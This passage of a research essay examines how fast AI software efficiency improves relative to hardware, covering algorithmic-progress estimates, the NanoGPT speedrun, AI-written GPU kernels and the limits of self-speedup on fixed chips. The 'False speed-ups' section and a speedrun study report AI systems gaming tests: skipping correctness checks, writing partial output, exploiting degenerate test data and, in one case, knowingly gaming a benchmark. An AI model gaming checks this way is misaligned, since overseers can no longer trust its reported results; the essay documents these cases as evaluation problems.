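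Counting operations could also make progress look too large if new methods had a large fixed overhead that the formulas leave out. Matrix multiplication is an example. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors, which need fewer operations in theory but help only with enormous matrices. But in the 65% of algorithm families where they could count the steps more exactly, the gains were nearly the same as the formulas gave.

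Across these studies, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts typical software progress at the equivalent of doubling the available computing power every one to two years, with wide variation. Koch's figures imply slower progress, since a 50-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling about every three and a half years, and a ninefold gain is a doubling about every six.

### Which hardware gains reach a language model?

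How software compares with hardware also depends on how hardware speed is measured. For decades, programs simply ran faster on each new processor. Lecturers at MIT (2022) date the end of that period to 2004, when clock speeds stopped rising steadily. Most of the growth in hardware speed since then has come from doing more operations at once.

| Measure | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
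| 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA chips | 2012–2022 | 80× | 55% |
| Memory bandwidth of NVIDIA chips | 2012–2022 | 17× | 33% |
| One unchanged planning solver on desktop processors | about 2000–2020 | 20× | 16% |

The first two figures come from Ma and Patterson, and the third comes from Koch and colleagues. The modern processor in Koch's test had a clock about 5.4 times faster than the old one, so the rest of the 20-fold gain came from other improvements, such as completing more instructions per clock cycle and reading memory faster.

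The solver studies therefore compared software with the slowest of these three trends. Parallel hardware was improving much faster, but the solvers made little use of it. As of 2020, none of the leading planning solvers that Koch and colleagues knew of could use graphics chips, because these chips suit dense tables of numbers and the tables in planning problems are mostly zeros. Language models benefit much more from parallel hardware because they mostly do dense arithmetic.

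However, decoding a single stream on one chip gets only the 17-fold gain, because its speed depends on memory bandwidth. The newer B200 has about 2.4 times as much bandwidth as the H100.

The gain is smaller still when a model runs across many chips. Erdil's simple formula implies that with 17 times the bandwidth, a large model would generate a single stream only about 2.6 times faster if the delays between chips stayed the same. Software can matter more than a new generation of chips for the speed of a single chain of reasoning. In Erdil's more detailed model, the H100 is only 15% faster than the A100, while engineers at LMSYS made Ling almost four times faster without changing chips.

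Hardware counts for more in throughput, because large batches make much better use of the extra arithmetic. But arithmetic figures from different years may not measure the same thing. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of more than 180 AI chips, notes that developers have been moving to number formats with fewer bits, on hardware built to handle them. Some of the progress therefore came from chip design and quantisation together. An AI with fixed chips could still switch to smaller formats, but it may gain less if those chips weren't built for them.

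### Would the same hold for AI?

Software gains matched hardware gains for SAT solvers and planning software, which is some evidence that they could do the same for language models. These problems are a better guide to AI than a random textbook algorithm, since many skilled people work on them and any gain is worth money. But researchers also tend to measure progress where there has been plenty of it, so these examples may overstate how fast software usually improves. Sherry and Thompson's survey partly corrects for this, and the typical algorithm in it improved much more slowly.

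The survey may be too pessimistic about AI, however, because it covers only algorithms that give exact answers. A language model can be as useful as its predecessor without producing exactly the same text, so its developers can round the weights, skip most of the experts or train a different model. Sherry and Thompson suggest that approximate algorithms may have drawn researchers away from exact ones, in which case the survey would miss much recent progress.

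They also suggest that better algorithms matter especially for machine learning because its datasets are so large. This applies less to decoding, where the KV cache has already produced such a gain. Attention over long texts is a more promising target, because the work per token still grows with the length of the text.

Even when researchers hold hardware fixed in a test, it wasn't fixed while developers were creating the software. The developers of the 2019 SAT solvers could try out their ideas on modern computers, and only the final programs had to run on a 1999 PC. With only 1999 PCs, they could have run far fewer experiments and might never have found some of the techniques.

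Hardware has also determined which techniques were worth developing. Dongarra (2025) traces how programmers produced new linear algebra libraries as hardware changed. In the 1990s, LAPACK made better use of caches. ScaLAPACK followed for machines whose processors have separate memories, then PLASMA and MAGMA for many-core processors and graphics chips. Once chips stop changing, programmers can finish adapting to them, and this source of gains ends.

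Memory also makes it hard to separate software gains from hardware gains. In 2008 researchers published a linear programming problem with 29 million variables that no existing solver could handle. The methods that worked needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had at the time. The first successful run, in 2009, took 139 days. Koch and colleagues report that modern software on a much larger machine needs 16.5 hours, a 200-fold improvement that combines both kinds of gain.

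This suggests that past software gains overstate what people would have achieved with frozen hardware. But Leiserson and colleagues argue that programmers neglected efficiency for decades because the next chip would make their programs faster anyway. Many more people might have worked on software if chips had stopped improving. We can't tell from the record which effect would have been stronger, because chips kept improving throughout the periods studied.

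## How quickly does AI need less computation for the same ability?

Published estimates of the yearly drop in computation needed to train AI to a given ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI. Over three years, the low estimate compounds to a 27-fold reduction and the high one to a 216,000-fold reduction.

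These figures are for training, and they only partly indicate how fast a model runs once it is trained.

### Measuring the fall

Researchers choose a level of ability, usually a test score, and look for later models that reach it with less computation. If the first model needed C₁ operations, and another one t years later needed C₂, then

annual gain = (C₁ / C₂)^(1/t)

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured this for image recognition. They found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less training computation. The computation needed had fallen about 1.7-fold a year, halving every 16 months.

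Language models are harder to compare over long periods because early models fail nearly every question on a test and later ones pass nearly all of them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* instead used prediction error, which measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. It fitted an equation to 230 models, 103 of which were transformers, the design behind most current language models. The computation needed to reach a given prediction error fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. The paper attributes a sevenfold gain to the transformer, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

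### Higher estimates, wide ranges

Later studies mostly found faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates capability on a common scale and tracks the training computation needed to reach a given level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, fits a separate line for each level of ability. Epoch AI's most recent overall figure is in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho, who also worked on the two earlier papers.

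| Estimate | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI, Scher's overall guess | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's overall guess | 10× | 2–50× |

The 60-fold figure in Scher's title is a weighted average over levels of ability. The median of the same lines is 16-fold, so the choice of average changes the estimate by nearly a factor of four.

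Each trend line is based on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. Extended over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold gain, but the gap only reflects a difference in efficiency between two companies that summer.

Statistical models have this problem too. Ho explains that one of his papers assumed every company had equally good software at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Companies also rarely publish how much computation they use for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from that stage.

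Ho nevertheless thinks "several times per year" is a safe estimate, partly because different methods all support it. In his one example, OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b does much better than its 2020 model GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same amount of training computation. Using the scores of other GPT models to convert that improvement into computation gives a 2- to 5-fold reduction a year.

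Ho's guess of a 10-fold gain a year is hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. It implies a roughly million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart but have similar basic designs. Better data explains some of the discrepancy, and a few changes that save more computation in bigger training runs may explain another part.

### Better data and distillation

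Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web text, but they now filter it heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. Ho suspects that most of the measured progress comes from such work and that "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for it. Hans Gundlach is more doubtful in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. He estimates that better data gave perhaps a 2- to 4-fold gain between GPT-2 and later copies of it, and thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 with far less computation just by using more text and repeating it less.

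Distillation gives some of the largest savings. Developers train a small model on a large model's outputs as well as on raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training computation.

The 3% leaves out the computation used to train BERT. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out the original model's training too, so a distilled model looks like a 30-fold improvement even though most of the computation behind it was done earlier. Distillation also doesn't give a developer a model more capable than the best one it already has.

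The omission hardly matters for an AI trying to run faster on its own chips, because the large model already exists. But the speed gain is much smaller than the training gain. A text-generating model with 40% fewer parameters would run about 1.7 times faster on one chip. On many chips, it would run only about 1.3 times faster under Erdil's square-root rule for large dense models.

### Gains that grow with scale

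Some algorithms save the same share of computation in training runs of any size, while others save a larger share in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a made-up example of a method that halves the computation needed for a run of 10^15 FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by training old and new designs at several sizes. The old design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, the choice between two common training procedures, SGD and Adam, made about the same proportional difference at every size.

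The paper then extended these trends to the size of real training runs. Gundlach estimates that all the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 together give a 155-fold gain in a run of about 10^18 FLOP. Ho reports that the gain exceeds 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. Most of the larger gain comes from two changes: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and "Chinchilla rebalancing", which changed how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training text.

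So if a company had adopted the transformer and then bought more chips, its algorithmic efficiency would have kept rising without any new invention. The usual estimates credit all of that gain to software. With a fixed set of chips, this source of progress mostly stops. A developer could still get more computation by running the same chips for longer, but in the experiments Ho cites, quadrupling the computation raised the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of only about 1.8.

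Frontier companies already have the chips for enormous training runs, so a design that scales better than the transformer would deliver its full benefit at that size immediately. Ho accepts that such designs may exist but thinks they are probably hard to find, because no one has found one yet.

The 20,000-fold figure rests on limited evidence. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the paper extrapolates the trends another five orders of magnitude beyond its data. It also includes no experiments on data quality or post-training. Ho points out that models improved during the year before his newsletter without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

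### What reaches inference?

If a developer cuts training computation tenfold by shrinking the number of parameters and the number of training tokens equally, a single stream runs only about 3.2 times faster on one chip. Training computation is roughly proportional to the product of those two numbers, so each falls by √10, or about 3.2. For a large model spread over the best number of chips, the square-root rule reduces the speedup to about 1.8.

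Developers can instead train a smaller model on far more text. This takes extra computation during training but saves computation on every token the model generates, so it reduces total computation if the model generates enough text. An AI that planned to use most of its chips to run copies of itself would have good reason to do this.

Computation per token fell sharply between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which came out five years later. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for each token. gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters and, as a mixture of experts, uses about 3.6 billion of them for each token. That is nearly 50 times fewer than GPT-3 uses, or slightly more than a halving every year, and gpt-oss-20b also scores much better.

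Price data cover more models, but prices also fall for reasons other than reduced computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the price per token for a given benchmark performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the paper looks only at models with published weights. Any company can serve these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After the paper also divides out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline is about threefold a year.

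*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the price study's estimate, a halving every 7½ months, with two others. Epoch AI's older estimate is a halving every 8 months, and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, works out to a halving every 6 months. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI's figure is for training, Amodei's is informal and the price study's is for inference.

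The threefold estimate also combines every kind of software gain. A better kernel, 4-bit weights, speculative decoding and a smaller model all lower the price. NVIDIA's reported cut in the cost of gpt-oss-120b, for example, didn't change the model's ability. Multiplying the threefold rate by separate allowances for execution gains and work reduction would count them twice. Price also depends on how fast the operator chooses to run each stream, so a token may be cheaper only because it is generated more slowly.

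### Tokens per task

The time a user waits depends on how much the model writes as well as how fast:

time per task = tokens per task / serial speed

At 35 tokens/s, a model takes about 9 seconds to write a 300-token answer. A model that runs at 1,000 tokens/s but first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning spends 20 seconds on that reasoning. The second model takes more than twice as long to answer, even though it generates tokens almost 30 times faster.

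Some algorithmic progress has made this exchange. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold increase in training computation on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on the mathematics test MATH. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its research, calls this as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. But these models score higher by writing more before they answer, so a measure of training computation alone includes the tenfold benefit but not the longer wait.

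A model can also get faster by reasoning less. If it learns to reach the same answer with half as many reasoning tokens, it finishes in about half the time at the same number of tokens per second. This gain would not show up in the hardware ceiling or the price per token. It would show up in the cost of running a whole benchmark, which *The Price of Progress* recommends that evaluators publish.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

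Secret training budgets, changing chips and overused tests complicate most of these comparisons. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with its code and records in *Modded-NanoGPT*, avoids these problems by fixing the machine and the target. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s until its average loss on a set of web text falls to 3.28. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. An average loss of 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens.

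The target matches a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained in 45 minutes in 2024. Contestants may change nearly anything except the stream of text that the model trains and tests on. Results vary between runs, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that they didn't hit the target by chance.

| Date | Record time | Speed-up since previous row |
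|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | |
| early October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8× |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | 8.3× |
| July 2025 | 2.86 min | 1.05× |
| October 2025 | 2.35 min | 1.2× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 1.6× |
| by October 2026 | 39.9 s | 2.2× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | 6.0× |

For a while the gains were shrinking. The first 20 records made training 15 times faster, and the next 52 only doubled that speed. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025. One reader of that post had thought the contest was saturated.

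Then a single entry combined many changes, including 8-bit arithmetic, a shallower network and a large table of short word sequences, and cut the time by 41%. The next entry, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), cut it by 83%. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the H100s did the training, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each sequence. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This entry draws on about 50 times as much text as the October 2025 record used for training, but anyone who had extended the 2025 trend would still have badly underestimated what was possible on the same eight chips.

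METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted techniques made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest another 1.6 times. Much of the early speedup therefore came from catching up with research done elsewhere, often on far larger machines. Invention became more common later, when borrowed ideas had begun to run out. AI agents shared the credit for four of the records.

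Almost all of the gain up to early 2026 came from doing fewer operations. Gundlach estimates that everything else, including better use of the chips, made training only about 1.1 times faster. Karpathy's starting program was already well optimised, so little was left to gain that way. Better use of the chips mattered more before 2024. METR cites Whitfill's estimate that training GPT-2 became 707 times faster on fixed hardware after 2019, while the number of operations fell only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, that reduces the number of operations roughly 30-fold, which leaves a factor of about 20 from running the operations faster.

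Gundlach's figure for the speedrun is only 1.6-fold a year, although the contest achieved a 31-fold gain in under two years. He spreads that gain over seven years because he treats the contest as a proxy for progress on GPT-2-style models since 2019. The figure also applies to a tiny model and excludes gains from better data. A rough allowance for data raises it to about 2.2-fold a year.

Many of the tricks also work on somewhat larger models. When the organisers first scaled the method up to a 350-million-parameter model, training took 29 minutes instead of 5.8 hours. The October 2024 version was about 3.5 times faster than Karpathy's on the small model and 2.5 times cheaper at 1.5 billion parameters. Muon, a training procedure from the contest's third record, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

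The speedrun measures only training speed, so contestants get no credit for a model that generates text faster once trained. The main track also holds the model to about 124 million active parameters. A 400-fold speedup in training may therefore leave the model's tokens per second roughly unchanged.

### Does the same score mean the same ability?

Brunborg's model is a good test case because it reaches the same loss as Karpathy's in a different way. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on such passages, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 to 3%. With hints, the loss falls to between 0.03 and 0.19, which corresponds to probabilities of 83 to 97%. Most of the overall improvement comes from more ordinary repeated text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

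The 3.28 target is an average, so a low loss on some tokens can offset a high loss on others. If hints bring the loss down to 0.1 on a fifth of the tokens, the model could average almost 4.1 on the rest and still reach 3.28. It would then match the score of Karpathy's model but be noticeably worse wherever the text was new. Brunborg's model may do better than this on new text, but it could reach the target without doing so.

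Choosing better training data can have a similar effect. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with less than a third of the training tokens. Gundlach warns that Karpathy's data, filtered for educational value, may have been closer to what HellaSwag tests. Ho has the same worry about commercial models that companies tune for well-known benchmarks. He lowers the estimates of progress only slightly, because models seem to carry their skills over to other tasks, though he admits he can't quantify this.

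A model is less likely to pass a broader test by accident. Karpathy calculated that training a model to beat GPT-2 on 22 evaluations cost $73 in January 2026, compared with about $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison 2026, a programmer's blog). The cost fell 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware became cheaper. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about ten times cheaper per operation, which leaves a factor of about 60 for software, or 1.8-fold a year. This is far below Ho's 10-fold guess, though GPT-2 is too small to benefit much from changes that mainly help larger models.

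If a self-improving AI replaces itself with a smaller model that matches its benchmark scores, it runs faster immediately. But it may lose some of the ability it needs to find the next improvement, and the benchmark scores wouldn't show the loss.

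## Can AI systems find the remaining speed-ups themselves?

AI systems already speed up the software that trains and runs them. In the production cases with published figures, they cut total time or cost by 1% to 20%. The gains reported in tests are as high as several hundred times, but most of them come from starting with very slow programs or changing the computation, and a few are errors.

### A 23% gain that became 1%

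The first well-documented case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the next round starts from the best ones. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a matrix multiplication kernel used to train its Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit in a chip's fast memory, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tiles than the one Google's experts had written. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, but reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

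This is an execution gain, since the kernel still does the same multiplications. Amdahl's law explains why so little of it reached the total:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent in the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With s = 1.23 and a 1% saving, f is about 5.3%. In a training run that took 100 hours before the change, the kernel's share would have fallen from about 5.3 hours to 4.3. Cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only another 4.3 hours.

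Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured f for seven real workloads. It ranged from 8.9% to 58.2%. The highest figure was for a recommendation system, where AI-written kernels beat the existing ones on 41.7% of test problems, by a median of 1.552 times. Multiplying these together gives the projected saving:

58.2% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.6%

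The projected speed-up for transformers is only about 1%. They spend 80 to 86% of their running time in NVIDIA's matrix library cuBLAS and the attention kernel FlashAttention. Both are highly tuned, and Agarwal and colleagues treat them as out of reach.

That assumption looks too pessimistic. AlphaEvolve had already made FlashAttention about 32% faster in one configuration. The calculation also treats each kernel separately, so it leaves out the pauses between kernels. Much of the speed-up from megakernels comes from reducing those pauses.

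### A model that speeds up its own servers

The best production case so far supports the more optimistic view. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the system that serves its models. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote production kernels and looked for work that the system could calculate in advance, skip or do in parallel. According to OpenAI, these changes cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

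A 20% saving is hard to get by rewriting individual kernels. On KernelBench, which tests single kernels, AI-written code that beat the existing version typically ran 1.235 times as fast. Even if rewritten kernels accounted for the entire cost of serving, a speed-up of that size would save only 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol must have found larger speed-ups in some places or removed work outside the kernels, and OpenAI's description suggests it did both. The saving therefore comes partly from running code faster and partly from doing less work, but OpenAI doesn't give the proportions.

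GPT-5.6 Sol also improved the small draft model used for its own speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, started the training runs, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI reports that token-generation efficiency rose by more than 15%, which is a work reduction.

A 20% lower cost buys 1.25 times as many tokens. If the 15% comes on top of that and applies to all of the work, the total is about 1.44 times as many, or roughly half a doubling. That would be a large gain for a system that skilled engineers had already tuned for years. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting utilisation or estimate what its engineers would have achieved without the model. These are also efficiency gains, and the speed of a single stream may have changed by a different amount.

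People still did much of the supporting work. OpenAI's engineers invested heavily in tools to check the model's kernels, and had trained it to write in two of the company's own kernel languages. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a contest on NVIDIA's B200 chips. The agents wrote the candidate kernels, read the profiler output and suggested experiments. The human team set the goal and built the tests. When progress stalled, the team switched to a different family of models or had several agents debate the problem.

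As the model gets faster, everything around it takes up a larger share of the time. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* reports that engineers had cut the delay before the first token by close to 45%, but that users of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a very fast model, still had to wait for the CPUs that handle requests before they could use the GPUs.

### AI-written kernels against expert code

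KernelBench, a benchmark Stanford researchers released in early 2025, tests whether a model can write a faster GPU kernel for an operation written in PyTorch. At first, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the problems. In September 2026 Agarwal and colleagues reported that a frontier model wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 single-operation problems and beat PyTorch on 22 of them. The best open-weight model got 30% right and beat PyTorch on three.

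PyTorch's speed varies a lot between operations, so newer tests compare kernels with the hardware's limits instead of with PyTorch. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) takes 235 problems from 124 production AI models and scores each kernel against the best time a B200 could achieve. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) also calculates a performance ceiling for each problem and gives important kernels more weight, so a large gain on a minor kernel adds little to the score.

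The choice of baseline can turn the same result into a triumph or a near miss. In *KernelShift* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a matrix multiplication kernel for Apple's M4 chip. It started with a simple program that didn't use the chip's matrix unit:

| Stage | Speed compared with the expert library |
|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.004× |
| First correct kernel for the matrix unit | 0.37× |
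| Using all four of the unit's result tiles | 0.80× |
| Faster rearrangement of the input data | 0.94× |

The final kernel was over 200 times faster than the program the agent started with, but 6% slower than KleidiAI, a library that specialists had written for this kind of chip. The agent needed only 29 tool calls. It first had to work out how some of the chip's instructions behaved, using a compile error and two kernels that gave wrong answers.

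In scientific computing, AI-written code already runs faster than some expert programs. In *Omokage* (2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues asked 28 models to rewrite 30 small programs for NVIDIA's B300, with no limit on time or cost. One program, heat-3d, simulates heat spreading through a three-dimensional grid. Claude Fable 5.2's version ran 2.5 times as fast as EBISU, a hand-tuned program for this kind of calculation. It was 73% as fast as the researchers' own unpublished program, which they built by guiding an earlier Claude model. The previous model, Fable 5.1, had reached 38%.

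These results were also cheap to produce. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the strongest model in the test overall, rewrote all 30 programs in 38 hours for $421, or about $14 each. However, the programs come from a well-known collection, and most of the solutions mentioned the programs by name, so the models may have seen good solutions during training.

### Programs faster than the ceiling

Neon's correct programs ran at an average of 2.0 times the hardware ceiling, and Claude Opus 5.5's ran at 1.6 times. Those from Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, reached 0.32 times.

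A result above the ceiling means that someone made an error or that the program performs a different computation. Zhang and colleagues inspected every such result. Among the correct programs that kept the original algorithm, 103 beat the ceiling, and 66 of those did so by using number formats with fewer bits.

The ceiling was based on the B300 doing 32-bit arithmetic on its ordinary units, which can perform 75 trillion operations per second. Its tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices, can perform 2,250 trillion with 16-bit numbers. One standard method imitates a 32-bit multiplication with nine 16-bit ones. This takes nine times as many operations on units 30 times as fast, so it raises the ceiling by a factor of up to 3.3. Neon used this method in most cases where it beat the ceiling, and averaged 2.3 times the original ceiling with it. Opus 5.5 wrote its own kernels that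 split each number into only two parts, which takes fewer multiplications, and averaged 4.6 times the original ceiling.

These programs do more multiplications than the originals, so they hardly count as work reduction. They resemble execution gains, because they use a part of the chip excluded from the ceiling. The nearest equivalent for language models is low-precision arithmetic, which inference systems already use, so there is less left to gain this way.

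The other 37 programs reduced the number of bytes read. A heat simulation updates its whole grid at every time step, and the ceiling is based on reading the grid from memory each time. The faster programs kept pieces of it on the chip for several steps. Whether they beat the ceiling depends on how many reads it allows for. Two AI models first calculated the ceilings assuming that the chip reads each grid once per run, and the researchers then changed this to once per step. On jacobi-1d, Claude Sonnet 5.5's program ran at 12 times the revised ceiling but a little under half the original one.

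A few models found better algorithms. A program called adi repeats the same calculation for 239 time steps. Eight solutions for adi first split the grid's values into wave patterns. Each step multiplies a given pattern by a fixed number, so these solutions can raise that number to a power and skip the steps in between. Neon used the same idea to run jacobi-1d at 201 times the revised ceiling. Researchers had published this method for simpler simulations in 2021, but Zhang and colleagues found no earlier use of it on calculations like adi. The models had no internet access during the test.

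This method works only if every step is the same linear calculation and nobody needs the intermediate states. A language model's layers have different weights and non-linear operations between them, so developers can't use this method to skip layers. The result is some evidence that AI can find ways to reduce computation, but weaker evidence that a similar reduction exists for inference.

### False speed-ups

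In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system whose kernels supposedly ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel, listed as 150 times faster, was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

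Newer tests have had similar problems. Agarwal and colleagues found a kernel that scored a 283-fold speed-up because it wrote only 0.3% of its output. Hardware limits help catch such cases, since writing the full output takes a known minimum time.

Poorly chosen test data can have the same effect even when every answer is correct. In an early round of *Omokage*, the models had to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The random network contained so many links of length zero that every shortest route had length zero, and four models used this to beat the ceiling by 24 to 78 times. In another task, the instructions mentioned a special property of the test matrices, and five models switched to a faster method that fails on many other matrices.

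Zhang and colleagues recorded both cases as cheating and changed the data. The second case is less clear-cut than a kernel that skips its output, because speculative decoding also gains speed from regularities in its input. Without those regularities, however, speculative decoding slows down but still produces correct output.

Some faults appear only after long use. Zhang and colleagues had a separate agent look for bugs in programs that had passed the main test, and rejected 28 of those programs. One kernel written by Opus 5.5 froze on its 2.5-millionth call. In an 80-layer model generating 100 tokens/s, a kernel that ran once per layer for each token would reach that count in about five minutes.

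### Tests that measure training speed

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes two optimisation tests. In one, the model speeds up a kernel, and the score is its best result on a hard version of the task. In the other, it speeds up the training of a small language model, and the score is an average over about 30 attempts. The two oldest kernel scores below come from *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic card.

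| Model | Kernel test | Training test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 4.0× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 6.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× | 50.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× | 69.6× |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need about 40 hours to reach a 300× speed-up on the kernel test, and four to eight hours to reach 4× on the training test. Mythos 5 achieves speed-ups well above both.

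The scores also show how slow the starting programs were. If Mythos 5's 431-fold gain came entirely from better execution, the original kernel reached at most 0.23% of the hardware ceiling. Production inference code starts at 20 to 80%, so better execution can speed it up at most fivefold.

The training scores in the table are corrected. Anthropic discovered that its earlier runs had used whatever processor was available, which affected the measured times. On a fixed processor, Mythos Preview's score rose from 42.4 to 60.8. Without the correction, Mythos 5 would have looked 64% better than Mythos Preview instead of 14%.

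Public speed contests start from much better programs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce known improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, and the agents struggled even with detailed hints. Within a year, AI agents shared credit for a few new records in the real contest.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Each model could use 100 million tokens. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat the record of 1.98 seconds, but Claude Fable cut it to 1.828 seconds by shrinking the training images, which counts as algorithmic progress. Fable also gamed the test, in some cases knowingly, and people had to regrade much of its work to separate the real gain from the false ones.

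### Are the gains getting smaller?

On Anthropic's training test, scores rose 15-fold in the 11 months between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, then only 14% in the two months to Mythos 5. At the earlier pace, they would have risen about 64% in those two months. The kernel score rose 8% over the same period. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system cut the time of a protein-modelling kernel on an H100 from 1,161 to 1,114 microseconds, only 4% better than the previous automated result.

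This is consistent with programs approaching a ceiling, but two months is too short to establish a trend. The results also depend on the agents' effort. Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7 on the training test because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements, although its best attempts came close to the older model's. In *Omokage*, the researchers' reviewing model rated the stopping point as justified in only 6 of 840 sessions. Some agents gave up without a reason, and others continued long after progress had stopped.

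Scores are still clearly rising on tasks with known room for improvement. On heat-3d, for example, Fable's speed nearly doubled between two versions. Anthropic's tests have become less useful for tracking this progress. Anthropic didn't run them on Mythos 5.1, the next model in the series, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

Anthropic's internal experience suggests that AI is better at some kinds of speed-up than others. The Mythos 5 card reports that AI has accelerated engineering more than research judgment, and has increased the company's overall pace of progress by well under a factor of two. Execution gains are mostly engineering, and each attempt can be tested quickly. Algorithmic progress depends more on judgment, and a new training method can take far longer to test than a new kernel.

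Even for kernels, a faster model would speed up only part of the search. In *Omokage*, the four large Claude models spent 29 to 60% of their time running tools, such as compilers and test programs. By Amdahl's law, if the models' thinking took no time, they would finish only about 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast.

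## Is there a minimum amount of computation that software cannot go below?

A search for faster software can stall because the searcher isn't clever enough or because no faster program exists. To tell which, we need a lower bound, which is an argument that any program for the task must do at least a certain amount of computation.

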